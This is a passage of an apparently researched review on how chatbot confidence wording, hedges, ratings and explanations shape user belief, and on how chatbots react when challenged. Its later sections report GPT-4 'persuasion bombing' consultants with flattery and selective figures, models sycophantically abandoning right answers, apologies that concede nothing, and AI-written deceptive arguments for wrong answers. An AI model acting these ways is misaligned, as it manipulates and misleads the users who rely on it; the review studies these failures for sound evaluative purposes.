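Before participants learned about the twin, the results matched the calibration hypothesis. The confident witness was ahead until the error emerged and then fell far behind, a very large effect (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is the maximum). Learning about the twin restored about four fifths of the lost credibility and all of the lost support. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun found that credibility recovered fully in an earlier version of this experiment, so the small remaining loss is less certain than the recovery.

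The confident witness who guessed right was rated lower than the one who was wrong for a good reason (3.43 against 4.07). Participants were randomly assigned to the experiments, so the comparison is reasonable. People seem to treat confidence as a claim to have good evidence, and they judge the speaker by whether that claim was justified. This is sensible, because a witness who could not see the man's face may well be wrong next time. The unsure witness's ratings changed much less, presumably because that witness had claimed less. Pozzi and Mazzarella caution that a courtroom makes people think about evidence more than usual, though they expect the pattern to hold elsewhere.

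If good evidence excuses a confident error, a speaker who can give convincing reasons for an error may avoid the usual loss of credibility. None of these experiments tested that inference. The experimenters told participants about the twin as an established fact. If the witness had offered the story himself, participants might have suspected him of protecting his reputation. They also had only one mistake to forgive, and people would soon stop believing a witness who gave the same excuse every time.

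The inference is more worrying when the speaker gives reasons before anyone has discovered the error. The listener then hears a confident claim with apparently good evidence behind it, and so has less cause to check. Listeners have some protection because such evidence is hard to invent, but they have less when the speaker is a chatbot. Researchers could test the inference by having one witness mention a real twin and another make one up, then seeing whether listeners treat the witnesses differently before learning which twin exists.

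## How a chatbot's wording changes what people believe

People who don't know a speaker's track record tend to follow whoever sounds surer. Developers can change how sure a chatbot sounds without changing its accuracy, and researchers can test the effect by keeping an answer the same while varying a phrase, a confidence percentage or the amount of detail. Most of these experiments found that people believe an answer less when it contains a hedge. It is less clear how large this effect is, whether people believe an emphatic answer more than a plain one, and whether hedges help people reject wrong answers in particular.

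### Use the answer or look it up

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested whether people would rely on an AI's answer after seeing only the opening words of its reply. Participants read hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Malawi is, each followed by an opening such as "It is most likely" but no answer. They chose between "Use the AI's response" and "I'll look it up myself later". The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for German, French and Japanese, and each person judged 30 questions in that language and 30 in English.

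When the opening sounded certain, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the share of certain-sounding answers that were wrong when models took a separate multiple-choice test:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{sounds certain}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sounds certain}).$$

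For GPT-4o, this gives about 7% in English (0.66 × 0.11) and 12% in Japanese (0.79 × 0.15). When the researchers asked GPT-4o to state its certainty, it used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. But people took hedges less seriously in Japanese, so the extra hedging gave them little protection. Developers can't assume a translated hedge will have the same effect.

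*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people relied on the English phrase "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I am certain it's" 96%. These rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance.

These differences are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. Participants had little except the phrase to go on, and those in the bilingual study saw dozens of phrases in a row, which makes the contrasts stand out. Saying you will look something up is also easier than doing it. And because participants saw no answers, we can't tell from this method whether a hedge helps people avoid wrong answers or just makes them distrust right ones.

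### Plain statements and emphatic ones

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured people's beliefs before and after they read a complete AI response. In this preregistered experiment, 304 Americans used a slider to show how likely they thought a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion. They could move the slider after reading the response, which expressed low, medium or high confidence and contained either little or much supporting detail.

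On a 100-point scale, people moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after low-confidence responses, 15.6 after medium-confidence ones and 13.2 after high-confidence ones. Compared with the low-confidence tone, the medium tone also roughly doubled the odds that people changed sides, while the high-confidence tone did not clearly increase them.

The label "medium" is a little misleading, because these responses contained neither hedges nor words such as "undoubtedly". The language model wrote this way by default. The result suggests that emphasis adds nothing to a plain statement and may even weaken it. The weakening is less certain, because the main analysis compared the plain and emphatic tones only with the hedged one. But Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely more on plain answers than on emphatic ones.

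In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite. In their second experiment, 179 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. They gave the highest estimates when the answer began "I am sure", lower ones for "I am somewhat sure" and the lowest for "I am not sure". But "somewhat sure" is a mild hedge, and the middle tone in Wu's experiment had no hedge. Both results make sense if hedges lower belief and a plain statement already has most of the persuasive effect of a confident one. A chatbot therefore doesn't have to say it is certain for people to accept its errors.

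The AI in Wu's experiment was always right about the factual claims, although participants didn't know this, so the results don't show how people respond to wrong answers. The share of correct judgements rose from 63% to 80% after people read the responses. Hedging could only do harm in this design, by making people less willing to accept the truth. People moved away from the AI's position 23% of the time after hedged responses, compared with 18% after plain ones.

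The tone had more effect on people whose initial beliefs were weak. So wording may matter most on subjects people know little about, where they are also least able to spot an error.

### Longer and more detailed answers

Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches the reader. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's ordinary explanations. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and from a version of GPT-4o on trivia. For the exam questions, the researchers measured internal confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

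They then paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score would be 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored only 0.59 or 0.60. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. So the models' internal confidence was a usable signal of which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

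The second experiment varied length as well as tone. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words. People were more confident in longer answers but no better at telling right from wrong. Their discrimination scores were 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, and the statistical test favoured the hypothesis of no difference. If extra length raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike, it makes people more likely to accept both.

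In Wu's experiment, the detailed answers had more facts, statistics and citations. They moved beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position and more than doubled the odds that people changed sides. For the factual claims, this persuasion was useful because the answers were right.

Detail can also expose mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a puzzle game in which a human who could see the target pattern told GPT-4.1 which pieces to place. In an online study, 210 people in Britain read transcripts of these games from the human partner's point of view and said whether they would accept each move. With the AI's usual vague messages, they accepted 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece GPT-4.1 had chosen, people still accepted 79% of right moves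 but only 57% of wrong ones.

These readers knew which piece the human had asked for, so they could check the description against it. Most of Steyvers's readers lacked the specialist knowledge to judge the explanations. More detail helps people find errors when they have something to check it against. Otherwise, it may only make an answer look better informed.

### Percentages and labels

A developer could display a rating beside the answer instead of changing the wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included a high or low confidence label, a figure of 85% or 30%, or source icons with or without matching wording, while others had nothing extra.

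Half the answers were wrong, and some would have been dangerous. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Yet people scored wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy on average and right ones 3.78. The format of the ratings they were shown barely affected how accurate they thought the answers were. People may still have used the ratings, because the comparison between formats combined high and low ratings, whose effects could cancel out. Initial trust was highest with the simple labels and lowest with percentages.

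People may also interpret percentages differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some of whom took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had "double-checked", so there was no need to check again. ChatGPT encouraged the same mistake when it told Steven Schwartz that it had double-checked a fake case. The sample is too small to show how common each interpretation is, but the interviews show that even a perfectly calibrated figure could mislead someone.

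It is also unclear whether more finely targeted warnings would help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations stated in the answer, and for the answer as a whole. People's confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between these versions.

Feedback affects trust much more than an answer's format does. Once Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, format no longer had a detectable effect on trust, and correctness explained about half the variation. People were also much less influenced by human advisers' confidence when they could see the advisers' results. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, so the ratings participants gave before receiving it are probably a better guide to everyday use.

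The stakes also affected trust, since people trusted medical answers less than the others, whatever rating they saw. But the medical question was a stranger's and no participant had to take the drug, so the experiment can't show how a worried patient would react.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

The value of a hedge depends on which answers it makes people reject. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 Americans who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong, and could also search the internet. The fourth group worked without AI. The first group saw no hedges. In the second, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such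 as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

People who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the wrong answers, compared with 60% in the impersonal group and 52% in the first-person group. Acceptance of right answers barely changed, at 89%, 89% and 90%. Overall, the first-person group got 73% of the questions right, and the group without hedges got 64%. The people without AI did about as well as the first-person group, at 74%, so hedging mostly undid harm that the AI had caused. (An AI that is wrong half the time is an unusually bad adviser.)

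The table compares hedged and unhedged answers within Kim's two hedging groups. It also includes two conditions from the puzzle study, in which Poelitz and colleagues added hedges to the precise descriptions. In one, they hedged only wrong moves, which required knowing the correct piece. In the other, they hedged moves where GPT-4.1's stated beliefs showed high uncertainty, as a real system could do.

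| Hedge | Right answers accepted, without → with hedge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person, placed at random (Kim and colleagues) | 93% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
| Impersonal, placed at random (Kim and colleagues) | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% |
| Only on errors (Poelitz and colleagues) | none hedged | 59% → 34% |
| Placed by GPT-4.1's own uncertainty (Poelitz and colleagues) | 87% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

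In Kim's experiment, hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones, though the gap was small for the impersonal hedge. This analysis was exploratory and the estimates are imprecise. In the puzzle, by contrast, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lowered acceptance more for right moves (38 points) than for wrong ones (16 points). Those figures are uncertain too, because only 13 right moves carried such a hedge and the drop for wrong moves could be due to chance.

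Kim's hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right. They probably helped because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Someone who checks a right answer will usually keep it, and someone who checks a wrong one may discover the mistake. In the puzzle study, people could say they would ask the AI to explain or verify its move, but they never got a reply and could not see the piece for themselves. They had to treat the hedge itself as evidence, and it was poor evidence even when it was based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty, since 69% of those hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves.

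Hedges lower people's acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones if people can check the answers, or if the hedges fall mainly on errors. Otherwise, hedges may make people doubt every hedged answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Poelitz and colleagues cite Kim's experiment as evidence that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. That holds only within a group, where accuracy hardly differed between hedged and unhedged answers (76% and 74% with first-person hedges). The group that saw first-person hedges did significantly better than the group that saw none. Seeing some hedges seems to have made people warier of unhedged answers too, since the first-person group accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers (56%) than people who never saw a hedge (67%). An experiment that showed each person only one answer would miss this effect.

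First-person hedges helped most, but people who saw them were less inclined to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). Impersonal hedges had no such effect. People react the same way to human advisers who say they are "not sure". A company that judged hedges by how much people wanted to use its product could easily choose the less protective wording.

### How well chatbots place their own hedges

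Chatbots seldom hedge unless someone asks them to, and their hedges are only loosely related to their errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were openly assertive, but most of the rest were plain statements, neither hedged nor assertive, which people still find persuasive.

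Newer models do not necessarily express more doubt. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of replayed turns from the puzzle games, but the later GPT-5.5 asked on only 6.2%.

These rates, combined with Kim's results, give a rough idea of when such hedges do more good than harm. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong. A first-person hedge lowered acceptance by about 8.4 points for wrong answers and 3.7 points for right ones. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, hedging helps on balance when

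$$e \times 0.247 \times 0.084 > (1-e) \times 0.111 \times 0.037,$$

which is true when $e$ is above about 17%. With the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 26%. With the falls in acceptance from the puzzle study, where people couldn't check, it is about 52%. The calculation combines different tasks and models, so the thresholds are only illustrative.

At an error rate of 10%, first-person hedges would prevent about two false beliefs per 1,000 answers and make people reject about four right answers. Both numbers are small because the hedges are rare and people often ignore them. The hedges are worth having if false beliefs are more than about twice as bad as missed truths, as they may well be for drug doses. But as models become more accurate, hedges have to be better targeted at errors to remain worthwhile, because more of the answers they could cast doubt on are right.

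## What chatbots do when a user says they are wrong

People complain that chatbots argue harder when told they are wrong, and also that they back down at once, even when they were right. There is good evidence for both complaints, and although the two behaviors seem contradictory, some models show both.

### The consultants who questioned GPT-4

The best-known evidence that chatbots defend their answers when challenged comes from the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. "GenAI as a Power Persuader", by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz, Karim Lakhani and colleagues, calls this behaviour "persuasion bombing". Consultants used GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to a summary by the website State of AI, they worked from financial data and interview notes, and the researchers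 deliberately chose a task beyond GPT-4's abilities.

The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and picked out the exchanges in which a consultant tried to verify an answer by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies, or disagreeing and proposing something else. They then coded GPT-4's replies, sorting 14 tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: credibility, logic and emotion.

Walsh gives examples in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. GPT-4 appealed to its own credibility by apologising for errors while treating them as minor, setting out its calculations, or shifting the blame ("it seems you did not provide any financial data"). It appealed to logic with comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its original conclusion. Its appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant and writing as "we". When first challenged, GPT-4 added statistics. If the consultant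 persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised to try harder, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mixture of all three appeals.

Published accounts give different sizes for the study. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants and Walsh gives 72, while Skills4Good's *is ai persuasion bombing you* reports 244 consultants and 132 attempts at checking. Most likely, 244 consultants took part and 72 of them tried to check GPT-4's answers, making 132 attempts in total. This fits Walsh's description of the 72 as consultants "who attempted to validate" the outputs. It also fits the number of prompts, which averages about 18 each for 244 people but a less plausible 60 each for 72. If this is right, seven in ten consultants never challenged GPT-4 in any way the researchers counted, which may matter more than how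 it answered the rest.

The study is good evidence that GPT-4 often defended a conclusion when professionals questioned it, but weaker evidence that it was stubborn, because a good analyst also defends a sound conclusion. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) doubts that the case had a correct answer, and says that as a business student he might also have defended his approach against a professor. The case probably did have an official answer, since it appears to be one that some of the same researchers had used before, with graders marking recommendations right or wrong. But we can't dismiss Downes's comparison without knowing whether GPT-4 defended its wrong conclusions as hard as its right ones.

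The coding also counts almost any full answer to "why do you think so?" as persuasion, because figures and reasoning are classed as an appeal to logic. The escalation may partly reflect which conversations lasted, since a consultant who got a satisfactory correction had no reason to keep asking. Skills4Good says that GPT-4 argued harder in all 132 attempts "without exception", but Walsh says only that this happened "often".

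The replies also don't show what the consultants ended up believing. Randazzo told Walsh that users are persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. To test that, researchers would have to record people's views before and after each reply, or give some of them a chatbot that didn't argue. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the team's own article, says only that the extra data "could overwhelm" users. The data probably did persuade some of the consultants, since other experiments have found that information-heavy arguments from language models change political opinions, but this study can't show how many.

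Lifshitz blames the design of systems like GPT-4, which she says aims at "adoption and stickiness", but chat logs can't establish that. Downes offers the simpler explanation that a model told to validate its answer imitates what people do when told the same. The evidence covers only one task and one model, now several generations old, so it isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

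*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found both tendencies in the same models. The researchers asked each model which of two latitudes was right for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half the trials the model could see its first answer. In the other half the researchers hid it, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

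Most of the results concern Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer raised its internal confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information. When the advice contradicted its answer, Gemma changed 39% of the answers it could see and 85% of the hidden ones.

It also gave disagreement too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other one. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

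$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%,$$

so it should keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. A fall of that size would leave it only 37% sure, and it would switch to the less likely answer. Advice that agreed moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

A chatbot can normally see its earlier answers, so in conversation the two biases have opposite effects. It is too sure of an answer until someone contradicts it, and then it overreacts. This may explain much of the conflict between the two complaints. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that when users dispute a short factual answer, nearly all of the effect comes from the alternative they name, and very little from their saying that the model is wrong. Many of the consultants' challenges asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its view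 without offering another. The lawyer Steven Schwartz also offered no alternative when he asked ChatGPT whether the Varghese case was real.

But models differ too much for this to be a reliable rule. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven frontier models, comparing each reply with what the model did without the user's challenge. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.) Some challenges asserted the opposite answer, and others only questioned the first. How a model ranked on one kind was almost unrelated to how it ranked on the other, so a chatbot that withstands "are you sure?" may still give way to a user who names a wrong answer, or the other way round.

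Some chatbots very often abandon right answers when a user challenges them. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether the model was sure. Three of them abandoned between 50% and 74% of their right answers, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, abandoned 17%.

Chatbots can give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, even when they have the evidence for the right one. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence for the right answer along with a wrong suggestion. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for a model called Nemotron and by 12.6 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

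### One measure for both failures

Holding firm is good when the answer is right and bad when it is wrong, so neither habit is a virtue in itself. What matters is how much more often a model changes its wrong answers than its right ones:

$$\text{selectivity} = P(\text{change} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{right}).$$

A model that never changes an answer scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that always changes its answer scores 1 − 1 = 0. In both cases, the user can't tell from the model's reaction whether its first answer was right.

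In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 800 right. A user then challenges every answer, and each model changes 160 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers changed | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Right answers changed | 40 of 800 (5%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) |
| All answers changed | 160 | 160 |
| Selectivity | +55 points | −7.5 points |
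| Right answers afterwards | 880 | 680 |

A test that only counted changed answers would give both models 16%. But when model A changes an answer, there is a 75% chance that the first one was wrong, compared with 12.5% for model B. Users also learn something when model A keeps an answer, because the answers it keeps are right 90% of the time. The answers model B keeps are right 79% of the time, slightly less often than its answers were before it was questioned, so its users would do better not to question it.

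Models can differ greatly in how they respond when a user questions their answers. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asked several models "Are you sure?" One corrected seven wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong. Another corrected six but changed 72 of its 133 right answers to wrong ones, so most of the false beliefs a user took from it would have come from asking it to check.

Positive selectivity may still not be enough if a model is usually right, because there are then many more right answers to lose. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, works out the condition. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy before the challenge, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons. The change in accuracy is

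$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

so challenging the model helps only if $a < c/(c+k)$. At 80% accuracy, $c$ must be more than four times $k$, and at 95% it must be more than nineteen times. More accurate models therefore need to be more selective for a challenge to be worthwhile.

Strictly, $a$ should be the accuracy of the answers that people challenge. A user who knows the subject will mostly challenge wrong answers, and so can get by with a less selective chatbot than someone who routinely types "are you sure?"

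### How selective models are

Several studies from 2026 measured both rates under the same challenge. Lee tested small open models on multiple-choice questions. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tried several kinds of pushback on two even smaller models. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model by telling it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were.

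| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reply of at most 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reply of up to 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B, reply of up to 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.1% | 14.0% |
| Chemistry model | 22–32% | about 6% |

The right-hand column counts only changes to the correct answer. A model can also swap one wrong answer for another, especially in chemistry, where many wrong answers are possible, so the last rows somewhat understate how selective the models are. Even so, the chemistry model seems to have responded to criticism as if it were an instruction to change its answer rather than evidence about whether the answer was right.

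The first two rows show that a model's accuracy after a challenge depends heavily on whether it can work through the question again. With only 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B usually had to answer before it had finished reasoning, and its accuracy after the challenge was about the same or slightly lower. With up to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Huang and Zhang saw a similar contrast between frontier models. One re-derived its answers and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without writing out any work.

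Models are also more selective about which answers they change when mistakes are easy to see. Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one before asking again. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own right ones. Mistakes about obscure subjects are harder to see, and *Study*, a University of Arizona report on seven older models, found that all of them were more susceptible to users' false claims about such topics.

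The Arizona report gives some support to Pritchard's premise that chatbots usually retract an error once a user flags it, because four of the seven models corrected every error when given a second chance. But some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so a retraction may not last.

Newer models are not reliably better at changing only their wrong answers. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to keep its wrong answers when asked only "Are you sure?", and it also dropped four of 20 right ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the same model can make both mistakes.

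*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often two of Anthropic's models adopted a user's suggestion. Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestion came from a more credible source, including cases where the model should have changed its answer, the rates rose to only 27% for Opus 5 and to 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also harder to correct, and anyone ranking the models by the first pair of figures alone would have counted both in its favor.

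Training a model not to give way may also make it reject valid corrections. Ma and colleagues trained models to keep right answers under pressure, then measured how often they corrected wrong answers when given real evidence. On a fact-checking task, the training cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers by 33 percentage points, but it also cut the rate at which the model corrected wrong ones by about 50 points. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training improved both rates. The trade-off is common but not inevitable, and developers will only see it if they measure both.

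### Apologies that concede nothing

The opening of a chatbot's reply can mislead a user, in either direction, about whether the chatbot has changed its answer. GPT-4 apologised to the consultants but kept its conclusion. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. A user who read only the opening would often think that OLMo-2 had withdrawn an answer it was still giving.

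*Who Flips?* (2026) found that wording such as "you are right" or "upon reconsideration" was about six times as common in replies that changed the answer as in replies that kept it, so these phrases are not meaningless in general. But a user can't tell from one conversation whether a chatbot apologises selectively or to everyone.

A chatbot's final answer can also contradict its written reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put repeated pressure on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In some cases the working still reached the right conclusion, but the final answer changed to a wrong one. Most of the evidence comes from one family of models, Qwen3.

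Anthropic now counts excessive contrition as a form of sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that on the company's 1-to-10 scale, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 1.77. But a low score doesn't show that a model corrects wrong answers and keeps right ones.

An empty apology could also make an error that the chatbot defends more convincing, because the user may think the chatbot has considered the objection and found only a minor fault. None of these experiments tested that. A user can ignore the apology and compare the second answer with the first. If the conclusion is the same and the second answer adds no evidence that the user can check, the chatbot has not answered the objection.

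## Whether reasons given with an answer help people catch errors

When a chatbot gives reasons for its answer, the user has something to check, and many people hope this makes errors easier to catch. Any argument for a false claim must contain a false statement, a gap in the logic or a misleading selection of facts, and a careful reader may find it. On this view, false claims should be harder to argue for than true ones, and a wrong answer should do less harm when it comes with reasons.

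The opposing view is that readers who can't judge an explanation still take it as evidence for the answer, although a language model can write reasons for almost any answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision.

Testing these views requires separate figures for right and wrong answers. What matters is how much more often people accept the right ones:

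$$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

Reasons that raise both rates equally only persuade. Reasons that widen the gap help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether false claims are harder to argue for

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone. The others discussed each question in a chat with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them.

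| Partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the gain was 8.3 points and the loss was 17.5.

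These numbers overstate how persuasive the arguments for wrong answers were compared with those for right answers. People working alone were wrong only 30% of the time, so good arguments had fewer errors to prevent. Claude's arguments for right answers prevented about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made, while its arguments for wrong answers led people to miss about 22% of the questions they would have got right. The arguments for right answers therefore had somewhat more effect, but this may be because of what people already knew, not because they noticed weaknesses in the false arguments.

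Claude's influence also declined during the quiz. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed human partners, and this lead shrank by about one point per question. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers (1.6 points per question). When it argued for right ones, the decline was small enough to be due to chance. If the decline was steady, people still chose the wrong answer Claude argued for about 39% of the time on the last question. Human partners' influence stayed level, and people chose the wrong answers those partners argued for 35% of the time on average.

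An exploratory analysis suggests that people learned from the questions whose answers they knew. They followed Claude 73% of the time until they had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer despite its arguments, and 61% of the time after that. Learning this way works well when a partner argues for the wrong answer on a random half of the questions. With an ordinary chatbot, it has the same weakness as spot-checking, because the questions users can judge tend to be the easy ones.

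The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest why true arguments aren't reliably more persuasive than false ones. In the first experiment, participants rated the model's arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than its arguments against (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), although 26.5% of its factual claims for the theory were plainly false, compared with 11.8% of those against it. Results for newer models were mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 moved belief by 23 points when it argued for a theory and 17 when it argued against, while Gemini 3 Pro moved it by 16 and 25 points, respectively.

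When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of conversations, and in those it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. So false claims seem harder to defend using only accurate ones. But a reader can't tell from the argument alone whether the model is keeping to the facts. Even when a chatbot hasn't been told to mislead, it may invent supporting facts along with a wrong answer.

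### What reasons add to a bare verdict

Liu's quiz takers received a recommended answer and the arguments for it together, so either could have influenced them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their ratings. One group saw only the word "true" or "false", and the other also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

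A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, making both effects more than 40% larger.

Some readers noticed bad logic. When a deceptive reason did not support the verdict, it was less convincing for false headlines, with no clear effect for true ones. Reflective people were not detectably less susceptible to deceptive reasons. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive reason.

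The researchers had picked the most polished explanations, so GPT-3's unselected ones would probably have been less effective. The trivia results also need some caution because one published example is mislabeled. It treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and the correct explanation, that the box is orange so that searchers can see it, as deceptive. The headline results do not depend on such items.

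*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows both the benefit and the danger of explanations. In its experiment, 80 people each judged 20 claims from a collection that people had written to be hard to check. One group had no help, a second saw ten passages from Wikipedia, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation based on those passages, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against.

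| Help given | Accuracy where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One-sided explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Overall, people who read its explanations were about as accurate as people who read the passages (74% and 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people with no help. People who read both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not clearly more accurate than those who read the explanation alone.

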